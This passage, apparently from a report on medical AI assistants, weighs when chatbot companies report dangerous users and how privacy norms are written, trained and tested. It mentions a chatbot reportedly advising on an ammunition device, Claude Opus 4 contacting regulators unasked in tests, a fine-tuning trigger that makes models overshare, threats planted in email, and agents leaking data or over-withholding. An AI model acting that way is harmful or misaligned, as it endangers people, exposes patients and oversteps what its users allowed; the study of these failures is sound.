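Reporting dangerous users could also do harm by making others afraid to confide in the chatbot. Suppose that police action prevents one attack for every five dangerous users referred, or about 17 attacks. Suppose also that 100,000 of the 10 million users tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that it saves 200 of their lives by encouraging them to get help. For every 1% of these 100,000 users who stay silent for fear of being reported, two more people would die. If each attack would have killed one person, the policy does more harm than good once about 9% of these users stay silent. If the policy prevented a mass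 shooting, it could do more good than harm even at a higher percentage.

Nobody has measured how many users would stop confiding in an assistant. In the Wisconsin survey of girls at family planning clinics, some said that a rule about contraceptives would also deter them from getting tested for disease. If chatbot users reacted the same way, a rule about violence could keep people from confiding even if they are a danger only to themselves. The Dutch survey on chatbots suggests a smaller effect, since expected benefit mattered more to respondents than perceived risk. A company can reduce the effect by stating clearly which conversations it does and does not report.

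### The steps available

A company can do several things before it calls the police, and they differ mainly in who learns about the conversation.

| Step | Who learns about it | If the user may harm themself | If the user may harm someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response in the conversation | Nobody new | Always appropriate | Always appropriate |
| Human review | Company staff | Needed before anyone outside hears | Needed before anyone outside hears |
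| Contact chosen in advance | A friend or relative | Good for adults who have agreed | Risky, as the contact may be the target |
| Alert to a parent | The parent | Often useful for a teenager | Sometimes useful, with the same risk |
| Police | Officers, and perhaps a court | Last resort | Appropriate for a credible, serious threat |

The assistant's reply to the user comes first because it doesn't reduce anyone's privacy and it reaches every user, including those a detector would miss. The reply can also go badly wrong. According to Owen, *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and later advised her on improving it. If that is accurate, a better reply would have mattered whether or not anyone called the police.

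### When the user may harm themself

Suicidal thoughts are far more common than plans to kill others. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 10 million users, that would be 15,000 people. The detector and reviewers in the invented example would identify about 12,800 of them and wrongly include about 100 others, so about 99% of the alerts would concern someone who had shown such signs.

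The accuracy is high partly because an alert counts as correct here if the person has shown signs of suicidal intent, even though most people who do so will not attempt suicide. But a friend's visit to someone with suicidal thoughts is rarely wasted, even if the person was never going to act on them. A gentle step like this is therefore reasonable at a level of risk that would not justify sending the police.

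OpenAI began rolling out such a step for adults in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests how to begin.
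4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert guidance. It includes no details or transcripts.

This design avoids most of the usual objections to breaking a confidence. The user has consented in advance to sharing a small amount of information with a particular person for a particular purpose, and can remove that contact at any time. The warning in the third step gives her a chance to tell her friend herself. Because the feature is optional, it also fits the British guidance on respecting a competent adult's refusal.

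Its main weakness is that it helps only people who have set it up, which someone with no one to trust can't do. A contact can also become the wrong person to alert. If the lithium patient names her husband and later separates from him, an alert about self-harm would reach her opponent in the custody dispute. ChatGPT could reduce this risk by asking users every few months whether they still want the same contact. An hour is also too long for someone who has already taken an overdose, so the assistant must direct them to emergency services immediately.

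A parent can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify the parent if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

Alerting a parent is easier to justify than alerting an adult user's relatives, because parents are responsible for their children's safety. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. If a 15-year-old writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, reviewers need the option of contacting someone other than him, such as a child protection service. An alert to a parent should never repeat the reason she gave.

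Calling the police should be a last resort in cases of self-harm. A visit from officers can frighten someone in crisis, and in the United States officers have sometimes shot the person they came to help. The case for calling emergency services is strongest when the user has already done something life-threatening and the company knows where she is.

### When the user may harm someone else

When a user plans to kill someone, her refusal to consent can't decide whether others are warned, because another person's life is at stake. Her chosen contact is also often the wrong person to alert. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. An alert to her mother in June 2025 might have led to help or put her mother in danger sooner. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn, and it describes their alerts as a response to acute distress, not to threats.

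Families can still do things that the police can't. DeMeerleer's relatives once removed the guns from his house. Trained reviewers might therefore contact a parent about a teenager's vague talk of violence if nothing suggests the family is the target. When there is a specific plan, it is usually better to contact the police, since they can assess the threat and seize weapons.

*Tarasoff* is best known for the duty to warn an intended victim, but a chatbot company is badly placed to give that warning. It may know only the victim's first name and could easily frighten the wrong person, whereas the police can find the victim.

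OpenAI says trained staff first judge a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the account or send the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

If "imminent" means that an attack is hours away, the rule would have missed both Poddar and Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI flagged in June 2025, eight months before she acted. The Supreme Court of Canada's test of urgency is better because it sets no time limit. OpenAI has said it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account, which suggests that the company has moved toward a similar test.

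Banning a user for planning violence protects very few people on its own. It shows her that someone has read her messages, then leaves her alone with her plan. The company may also lose sight of what she does next, as it did when Van Rootselaar opened another account. Reviewers who issue such a ban should have to record why they did or did not refer the case.

A referral should contain only what the police need to assess the threat, such as the threatening messages and whatever identifies the user, and not six months of conversations about her medication. The police can ask a court if they want more.

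A hospital can handle all this more simply. Suppose the lithium patient types into the patient portal that she is going to kill her former partner. The assistant should immediately pass the message to a clinician on duty, who knows her history, can telephone her and already works under the state's rules and HIPAA's exception for threats. The hospital must make sure that a clinician is on duty, so that the threat doesn't sit unread in her chart until Monday.

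### Four proposals for the law

Lior, who compares the shooting to *Tarasoff* in Lawfare, favours a narrow duty to protect. The best argument for this duty is that a company may be the only party that knows about a threat, and that acting on a threat its staff believe is a small burden. OpenAI's present criteria are voluntary, and the company can change them at any time. California's law on therapists offers a workable model. A similar law for AI companies would make a company liable only if its staff actually believed that a user had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and would protect a company that took reasonable steps.

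Companies afraid of lawsuits might still report too much, and the study by Edwards suggests that mandatory duties on therapists may not have saved lives. A safe harbour for careful decisions not to report would help reduce over-reporting. The law would also need to specify whether a school counts as an identifiable victim. If it does not, the duty would not cover cases like Tumbler Ridge.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, prefers transparency to a duty to report users to the police. There is a good case for this. Forcing companies to report would turn a private service that people use like a diary into a source of police intelligence, and many innocent people would be reported. Nobody outside the companies knows how many accounts they flag, how many their staff read, how many they refer to the police or how often those referrals prove right. Without these figures,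 a legislature would have to guess every number in the invented example above.

O'Leary promised to work with Canada on transparency about police referrals. OpenAI's challenge to the privacy commissioner's order suggests that the law should not leave such transparency to the company. But publishing statistics would not have led anyone to check on Van Rootselaar, so transparency works better as an addition to a duty to warn than as a substitute for it.

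The Electronic Privacy Information Center has drafted a model bill for legislators to adopt that would require the police to get a warrant before obtaining someone's chats. To get a warrant, the police must persuade a judge that they have good grounds to look for evidence of a crime. Without that requirement, they could search for everyone who asked a chatbot about ending a pregnancy. The proposal looks more urgent after Corley's ruling. If the Stored Communications Act, the main federal statute limiting how the police obtain people's stored messages, does not cover chatbots, users would have to rely on the Constitution and company policy.

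A warrant requirement is compatible with warnings because it limits what the police can demand, not necessarily what a company may volunteer in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act already makes this distinction for the services it covers, allowing them to disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A law on chatbots would need a similarly narrow exception, because if companies could volunteer anything at any time, the police could avoid needing a warrant by asking for voluntary disclosure.

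Other lawmakers want to set crisis protocols by law, as Canada's Bill C-34 would. California did so with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the company must publish it. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025.

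Almost nobody objects to what these laws require. Showing a user a crisis line reveals nothing about her, so a false alarm causes only a moment's annoyance. However, SB 243 does not require a company to contact anyone, and its protocol does not cover threats to other people, so it would not have affected the decision OpenAI faced in June 2025.

The four proposals are more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest. A legislature could require every large chatbot company to adopt crisis protocols and publish figures, require police to get a warrant for chats, and impose a duty to act only when staff have read a serious threat and believed it. The duty is the riskiest of these, so it would make sense to collect the figures for a year or two first.

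### Should the model itself contact anyone?

An AI agent with access to email could send a warning itself, without a stranger having to read the conversation. It would also be faster than a human reviewer, which could matter for a user who has taken an overdose and might need help within an hour.

The main problem is false alarms. In the invented example, the automated detector raised about 10,000 of them to find 95 dangerous users, and the referrals were tolerably accurate only because human reviewers checked the alerts. A model that could read the whole conversation would probably do better than a simple detector, but it still couldn't phone the user to ask what she meant.

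A model is also easy to trick. Anyone who picks up a patient's unlocked phone could type a confession and send armed police to her house. Someone could do the same by planting a threat in an email that an agent will read.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that in simulated tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators or the press about apparent wrongdoing when it had access to email and was told to act boldly. In one test, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about what looked like falsified clinical trial data. A human employee who did that would have to be ready to explain the decision and accept the consequences, which a model can't do. The model may also have misread the only documents it was shown.

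The model should therefore pass its concern to people and let them decide whether to warn outsiders. It can contact an outsider itself if the user has asked it to. If a user tells her agent to text her sister whenever she misses her evening lithium, she has consented to her sister knowing about the missed doses. The same applies if she asks it to call an ambulance.

An AI assistant can pass on a concern only if someone is there to receive it. Without a review team, it can still urge the user to call for help. But it must not imply that help is on the way, because a user who believes the assistant has already called an ambulance may not call one.

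## Writing the norms as instructions for a model

Once developers have decided what an assistant should ask, look up, pass on and report, they usually write down the intended behaviour, train a model towards it and test the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the documents they use for this, though neither wrote its document specifically for medicine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

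OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

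The most important part for patients is a new section on memories, files and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the section's rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using a fact against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The model should also answer questions about how it used this context fully and accurately. If it does, a patient could ask whether it had read her therapy notes and find out that it had.

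*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information" when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules. It has also kept its red-line principles, which include a commitment to safeguard people's privacy in their interactions with AI (OpenAI, 2025). The 2025 edition instructed the model not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing to outsiders.

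Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. It lists "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among many values for Claude to weigh when a request could cause harm. Its few absolute prohibitions concern matters such as biological weapons, not privacy. Some protections for users apply whatever the business deploying Claude wants. For example, Claude should always direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, and should not help the business collect users' data illegally. Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgment on this and mistakes could do serious harm.

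Both companies leave most of the hard medical cases to the model. Almost anyone would keep a pregnancy out of a message to colleagues, but that example doesn't show what to tell a human resources department that is arranging lighter duties. Mowshowitz similarly argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's reference to professional norms also leaves the developer to decide which norms a chatbot should follow, since a chatbot has no profession. Therapists' norms, for example, include protecting people their patients threaten, and those norms differ between California and Texas.

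### Prohibitions, defaults and factors

A norm can be a fixed prohibition, a default or a factor to weigh. A fixed prohibition applies whatever the patient or the deployer (the organisation offering the assistant) says. A default applies until someone with the authority to change it does so. A factor is one of several considerations, and the model decides how much it matters in each case.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar structure. Users and developers can override defaults but not hard rules. For grey areas, the company lists considerations for the model to balance. The model can adjust some defaults, such as tone, from hints, but it needs an explicit instruction to change others, such as truthfulness.

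| Decision | Most suitable form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Factor to weigh | The model judges each case, and the patient can decline to answer |
| What to look up | Default | The patient or a clinician treating her |
| Whom to tell | Default of telling nobody | Only the patient, by an explicit instruction |
| Whether to warn outsiders | Fixed prohibition on doing so unasked | Nobody in the conversation |

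Instructions can leave the choice of questions to the model's judgment, because a question's value depends on the patient's situation and an unnecessary question does limited harm if she can refuse to answer.

A pharmacist can list the parts of a record that each type of question requires, and the assistant's tools can be built to look up only those parts by default. The list will sometimes be too short, so a patient or clinician must be able to extend it.

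A fixed prohibition on disclosing health information would prevent the lithium patient's agent from sending her medication list to her obstetrician, even if she asked it to. The instruction should instead be a default against disclosure that only the patient can change, because a deployer may profit from a disclosure and a model that acts on hints may infer permission she never gave. Hospital staff can still make the disclosures that the law allows without her consent, but they should make those decisions themselves.

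The norm on warnings needs the strictest form, a prohibition, because a model is easy to trick and can't check whether a threat is real. The model may still pass the conversation to the company's reviewers.

### Rules or judgment?

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing explicit rules even for very capable models. A model has only the current interaction to go on and seldom has full information about the user's situation, so a rule can supply context that the interaction lacks. Published rules let outsiders tell a fault from intended behaviour. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values. An instruction only to be helpful and safe would give the public no specific policy to debate and would leave every choice to the model.

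The last argument is especially strong in medicine. Kipnis and the *Tarasoff* majority disagreed about warnings because they made different assumptions about how patients behave and gave different weight to trust. A more intelligent model might predict patients' behaviour better, but the public should still decide how much weight to give trust.

One argument for relying on judgment is that rule-writers fail to foresee some cases. A rule against mentioning psychiatric drugs in letters would protect a patient if the letter went to her employer but could endanger her if it went to an anaesthetist. Anthropic's constitution adds that training Claude on a narrow rule could affect its behaviour more broadly. If Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as a system that cares more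 about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations.

Whether rules or judgment works better depends on how easily a mistake can be noticed and reversed. If the assistant asks an unnecessary question, the patient can ignore it. But if a letter containing her diagnosis reaches her employer, she can't retrieve it and may never learn what it revealed. Rules are therefore more valuable for deciding what to tell people and when to warn them, where mistakes are hard to notice or reverse, and judgment is safer for deciding what to ask.

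### Contextual integrity as a formal rule

Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum (2006) turned contextual integrity into a formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*. They described each message by the five features in Nissenbaum's theory and let the conditions of transmission depend on earlier events, such as a patient giving consent. They used this logic to express parts of HIPAA and of US laws on children's and financial privacy.

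A rule for the lithium patient's agent could look like this in a slightly simplified version of their notation:

send(*p*, *r*, *m*) ∧ contains(*m*, *q*, *t*) ∧ inrole(*p*, agent) ∧ inrole(*r*, employer) ∧ inrole(*q*, patient) ∧ *t* ∈ health → ¬revoke(*q*, *r*, *t*) **S** consent(*q*, *r*, *t*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "only if", and **S** means "since". In words, an agent *p* may send an employer *r* a message *m* containing a health fact *t* about a patient *q* only if *q* has consented to *r* receiving *t* and has not revoked that consent since.

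This is a negative norm, which restricts messages. The logic also has positive norms, which permit them. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every applicable negative norm, so an agent under this logic can't disclose something just because no norm forbids it.

A program can apply such a rule without error if it knows what each message contains, but the rule doesn't include a way to find out. "I need a morning off for the blood test that my medication requires" doesn't mention lithium, though a manager who looked up which medications require blood tests might guess it. Barth and colleagues allowed for rules about deducing one fact from another, but nobody can list every deduction a reader might make. A language model is better at spotting such hints. It could identify the facts a draft reveals, and a program could then check whether the patient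 has consented to sharing them.

*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an assistant that filled in web forms using a person's stored information. Before sharing an item, the model completed an "information flow card" recording details such as who would receive it and on what terms, then judged whether sharing it was appropriate. The researchers compared the assistant's choices with human judgments and found that prompting strong models to reason this way worked well. The method kept the structure of the 2006 logic but replaced its formal proofs with the model's judgment.

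### Sample clauses for a medical assistant

The following clauses are an illustration, and no company uses them. They are for an agent that can read the patient's record and send messages for her. If two clauses conflict, the higher one takes priority.

| Clause | Instruction | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | If someone may be in immediate danger, first tell the user how to get emergency help. | Fixed |
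| Honesty | Never mislead anyone about the patient's health, her consent or what you have done. | Fixed |
| Outsiders | Don't contact anyone about a danger unless the user asks. Pass it to the service's review team if there is one. | Fixed |
| Consent | Share health information only with people the patient has approved, and only the kinds of fact she has approved for them. | Default that only the patient can change |
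| Patient safety | Tell the patient about any serious risk to her health that you notice, even if it involves a sensitive fact. | Default that only the patient can change |
| Records | For a question about a medicine, open only her medicines, allergies, kidney tests and pregnancy status. Ask before opening more. | Default that she or her clinician can change |
| Relevance | Tell an approved recipient what the purpose requires, and leave out the rest, including details that would give it away. | Factor |
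| Questions | Ask for a sensitive fact only if the answer could improve the advice enough to justify asking. | Factor |

Suppose the lithium patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The records clause lets the agent open her medication list, where it finds lithium, and the patient safety clause requires it to warn her. It shouldn't ask why she takes lithium, because the answer wouldn't change the advice. It should ask whether she has already taken any ibuprofen, since several doses would be a reason to call a doctor or pharmacist promptly. It can suggest acetaminophen and tell her the suggestion doesn't apply if she has liver disease, so it doesn't have to open more of her record to check.

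She then writes, "I need Thursday morning off for my lithium test. Tell my manager." She has approved telling her manager about the absence but not about the drug. A suitable message would be "I have an appointment on Thursday morning and will be in by noon." If her employer grants time off only for medical appointments, the message may need the word "medical", and the agent should check with her before adding it.

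Finally, her obstetrician's office sends a message through the patient portal asking for a full list of her medicines. She has already told the agent to answer the office's questions about her pregnancy care. The agent should send the list, including the lithium and its dose, but not her therapy notes. If the same request came from an unfamiliar email address, the agent would first have to confirm who sent it.

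The clauses conflict if the patient told the agent last month never to mention lithium to anyone. The relevance clause favours including the drug, because lithium can affect the baby's heart and its level in her blood needs closer monitoring during pregnancy. The consent clause forbids including it and takes priority. But the agent can't leave out lithium and present the other medicines as a full list, because the honesty clause ranks higher still.

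The agent should therefore go back to the patient, explain why the obstetrician needs to know and ask whether it may include the drug. If she refuses, it can tell the office that she would like to discuss her medicines at the appointment. That reply neither reveals the lithium nor misleads the doctor. Because the priorities are ordered, the model also doesn't have to estimate how much keeping the secret matters to her.

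A strict order can also give a bad result. If the patient is unconscious and hasn't approved emergency access in advance, the consent clause stops the agent from telling an emergency doctor what she takes. Letting the model override the clause whenever it judged the stakes high enough would fix this case, but it would also let the model overrule her about the obstetrician.

Clauses also need worked examples. OpenAI says it favours hard examples near an important boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The obstetrician's request after the patient has asked for secrecy would teach a model more than the letter to her manager.

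### Training a model to follow the norms

A developer can put such clauses in the model's prompt, the text it receives before the conversation. This works best with strong models. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 invented tasks, such as writing an email from information in the user's files. A response counted as clean if it leaked nothing sensitive and left out nothing the task needed. Adding privacy instructions raised GPT-5.5's share of clean responses from 63.2% to 70.7%. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, the share fell slightly, from 18.9% to 17.3%.

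Instructions can also make a model too cautious. They cut Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% of responses but increased its omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. Researchers have therefore tried to train better judgment into the model itself.

One method, reinforcement learning, has a model try a task many times and makes the behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. Lan and colleagues (2025) applied it to contextual integrity in a method called CI-RL. Each practice task came with a list of facts to include and a list to withhold. *It Takes Two* gives the scoring rule:

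score = (share of required facts included) − (share of forbidden facts included)

Suppose a letter to the obstetrician should contain four facts and leave out five others. A draft with three of the required facts and one of the forbidden ones scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. A blank letter scores 0, and so does one that reveals everything (1 − 1 = 0), so the rule rewards neither. But it checks for particular strings of text, so a letter that replaced "lithium" with "her mood stabiliser" might avoid the penalty.

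The score also doesn't identify which part of the model's letter was wrong. SELFCI, a method *It Takes Two* introduced in May 2026, gives more detailed feedback. It starts from the ideal that forbidden information should make no difference to what the model writes. An agent that knows about the patient's lithium should write her manager the same letter as an agent that doesn't.

SELFCI trains the model in four steps:

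1. The model receives a task along with the lists of required and forbidden facts, and writes a reason for including or withholding each one.
2. One copy of the model reads the reasons for including facts and acts as a teacher of completeness. Another copy reads the reasons for withholding facts and acts as a teacher of discretion.
3. The model being trained answers the task without seeing any of the reasons.
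4. At each word, or piece of a word, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of both teachers.

The target is proportional to the product of the two teachers' probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its influence. By default, the two have equal influence. Suppose the next word in the letter to the manager can only be "lithium" or "appointment", and the completeness teacher gives "lithium" a 30% chance while the discretion teacher gives it 1% (both figures are invented). A simple average would be 15.5%, but the combined target is about 6%, because a word needs a high probability from both teachers to get a high probability in the target.

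The researchers compared the methods on tasks that the models had not seen in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the share of responses that included what was needed and withheld the rest rose from 23.3% to 43.3% with CI-RL and to 53.4% with SELFCI. Most of the gain came from better withholding. The model included the required facts in 62.2% of responses, down from 68.2% before training.

Including the reasons in the first step helped. When the researchers gave the teachers only lists of allowed and forbidden facts, the share of fully correct responses fell from 55.3% to 51.5% for one model and from 57.3% to 45.2% for another. This modestly supports combining rules with judgment, because models learned the same boundaries better when the training explained them.

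Models still leak often after SELFCI training. On a separate test with agents, it reduced one model's leakage only from 56.6% to 47.1%. The researchers examined only final responses, so the results don't show whether training reduces access to a patient's record that the response doesn't mention.

Both methods learned from lists that a language model had helped invent. PrivacyAlign, published in June 2026, used human judgments instead. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people, who compared pairs of responses to 1,350 scenarios. About a fifth of the scenarios involved health care. The participants marked leaks and omissions, chose the better response and explained why.

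During training, the model wrote four responses to each task. An AI judge compared them in pairs after reading what people had said about two earlier responses to the same task. The judge was a copy of the same model that had not received this training, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model's knowledge. The researchers also penalised very short responses, to stop the model from protecting privacy by saying almost nothing.

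The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, another small model, without extra privacy instructions. It compares this method with CI-RL and with a separate reward model, which had learned to predict people's preferences but did not see their comments on the task it was scoring.

| Training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
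| Reward model trained on human preferences | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge that read human comments halved leaks without increasing omissions. The other two methods reduced leaks partly by teaching the model to leave out information the task needed. A medical assistant trained that way could omit lithium from a patient's medication list.

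Even the best result here is far below what GPT-5.5 achieved without special training, and nobody has shown that these methods would help a model of that size as much. The human judgments also have limits. Pairs of participants agreed in 78.4% of cases on whether a response leaked information, and they were English speakers recruited online, not patients or clinicians judging their own field. A developer of a medical assistant should collect judgments from patients, who know how exposure would harm them, and from clinicians, who know which omissions are dangerous.

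### Harmless training can undo the norms

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for a particular job. In January 2026, *Privacy Collapse* reported that fine-tuning can make a model much worse at judging what to share, even when the training examples contain no privacy violations.

The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one response, the assistant asked before using information from elsewhere, such as the user's emails, and in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. They trained copies of several models on one set of responses or the other, then tested them on unrelated decisions about sharing personal information.

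Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models after training on the assistant that didn't ask, and by 98.1% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with less than 1.5% after training on the assistant that did ask. "Harmless" slightly overstates how benign the examples were, since they taught the model to use personal information without permission, though only in settings where that was acceptable.

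The experiments with ordinary data are more worrying for health care. Training on empathetic conversations reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 24.3%, and training on customer support conversations reduced it by 17.1%. Training on school mathematics problems had almost no effect. A hospital that wanted a kinder assistant might well train it on empathetic conversations. The most damaging examples tended to be long exchanges in which someone described their feelings and the assistant responded warmly, and good support for a distressed patient can look the same.

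The hospital might not notice the damage. After training on the empathetic or customer support data, the models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, and they kept their general knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to share too much only when a trigger word appeared. Those models behaved normally without the trigger, so a hospital that buys a fine-tuned model from a supplier could miss a deliberate flaw even if it tested the model for privacy.

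These results support Anthropic's concern that teaching a model a narrow lesson can change its unrelated behaviour, but they don't show that the company's preferred remedy, teaching judgment instead of rules, would prevent this. The study also used models that were old by late 2026 and only one kind of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning may have different effects.

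The researchers reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Removing the worst 10% of the empathetic examples cut GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half the examples of the assistant that didn't ask with examples of the one that did cut the loss from 98.1% to 65%.

A hospital that fine-tunes an assistant on warm conversations should therefore include many examples where the assistant is just as warm but asks before opening another part of the record. It should also keep its limits on the assistant's tools, because fine-tuning can't loosen those limits.

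## Testing whether a model keeps confidences and still helps

After a hospital has written its norms and set up an assistant to follow them, it still has to test whether the assistant does. The test must count both leaks and wrongful withholding, because an assistant could avoid every leak by refusing all requests, or avoid withholding anything by pasting the whole record into every letter.

### Two error rates

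For each test case, someone lists the facts that the recipient needs and the facts that the recipient should not get. Two rates follow:

leak rate = forbidden facts disclosed ÷ all forbidden facts

withholding rate = required facts left out ÷ all required facts

If a letter to the lithium patient's obstetrician includes three of four required facts and one of five forbidden ones, its withholding rate is 25% and its leak rate is 20%.

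The two rates can be plotted on a square, with the leak rate on the horizontal axis and the withholding rate on the vertical axis. A perfect assistant is at the bottom left corner, one that refuses everything is at the top left, and one that reveals everything is at the bottom right. A model that includes facts at random falls on the straight line between the top left and bottom right corners. The further a model is below that line, the better it distinguishes required facts from forbidden ones.

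The simulated workplace tasks of Fu and colleagues show how much a single score can hide.

| Model | Leak rate | Withholding rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 5.4% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate of the nine models tested, but it left out almost half of what recipients needed. GPT-4.1 passed on nearly as much useful information as Grok-3 but leaked less than half as much.

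Newer models differ in the same way. Tamber and colleagues counted responses instead of facts and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini leaked about equally often (28.9% and 28.1%). But GPT-5.4-mini left out something important in 36.8% of responses, compared with 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Sometimes neither model is better on both leaks and omissions. Without extra privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (23.3% of responses against 34.1%) but omitted something more often (18.3% against 10.8%). On these figures, Claude Opus 4.7 is the better choice only if an omission does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a leak. An omission probably does that much harm in a letter to an obstetrician but not in one to an employer, so a hospital should measure both rates separately for each kind of recipient.

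The measure of helpfulness also has to be independent of the measure of privacy. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested agents with long-term memory on 288 invented cases. With one memory system, masking personal details cut the share of cases with a disclosure from 13.9% to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Filtering the agent's answers also cut disclosures to zero, and completion rose from 20.1% to 27.8%, but most of that gain came from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. The filter brought no comparable improvement on the other tasks.

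### Models that know the rule and break it

The early tests mostly asked models to judge what people may share. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, introduced a test called ConfAIde with four levels of difficulty:

1. Rate how sensitive a type of information is.
2. Judge whether a particular use of it would meet people's expectations.
3. Speak for a character who knows a friend's secret and has a reason to tell someone else.
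4. Summarise a meeting in which colleagues discussed a secret about someone who joined later, along with news that everyone needed.

GPT-4's ratings correlated closely with people's at the first level (0.86) but only weakly at the third (0.10). When summarising meetings for everyone who attended, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to preserve privacy. GPT-4 revealed the secret, left out news, or did both in 42% of summaries, and ChatGPT in 74%. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step barely changed how often it revealed the secret but raised its omission rate from 10% to 21%.

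Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, tested whether models that recognise a privacy violation also avoid committing it. They collected 493 examples of sharing that would break a privacy norm and turned each into a task in which an agent had already read someone's emails, calendar or notes. They asked the model whether sharing the sensitive fact would be acceptable, then had it write the message that completed the task. With privacy instructions, GPT-4 answered 99% of the questions correctly but leaked in 24.5% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered every question correctly but leaked in 37.3%. Quizzing an assistant about HIPAA therefore tells a hospital little about whether the assistant will leak patient information when it writes messages.

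Shao and colleagues also calculated the leak rate among helpful messages only. One small model, Zephyr, had the lowest overall leak rate of the nine tested, at 19.3%, but its rate was 34.9% when it did what the user had asked.

All these models are long out of date, but current agents still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent had leaked, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

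They found that Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different agent software, so a hospital should test the finished product, not just the model inside it. They also found that agents protected obvious secrets much better than indirectly revealing details, leaking on average 29.4% of social security numbers but 76.5% of booking details. A patient's manager would learn almost as much from a booking at a psychiatric clinic as from the diagnosis itself.

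### MedPriv-Bench

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MedPriv-Bench*, built a test specifically for medicine. It measures whether a model can answer questions about a patient's record without repeating the most sensitive facts in it. They created 2,938 cases in four steps:

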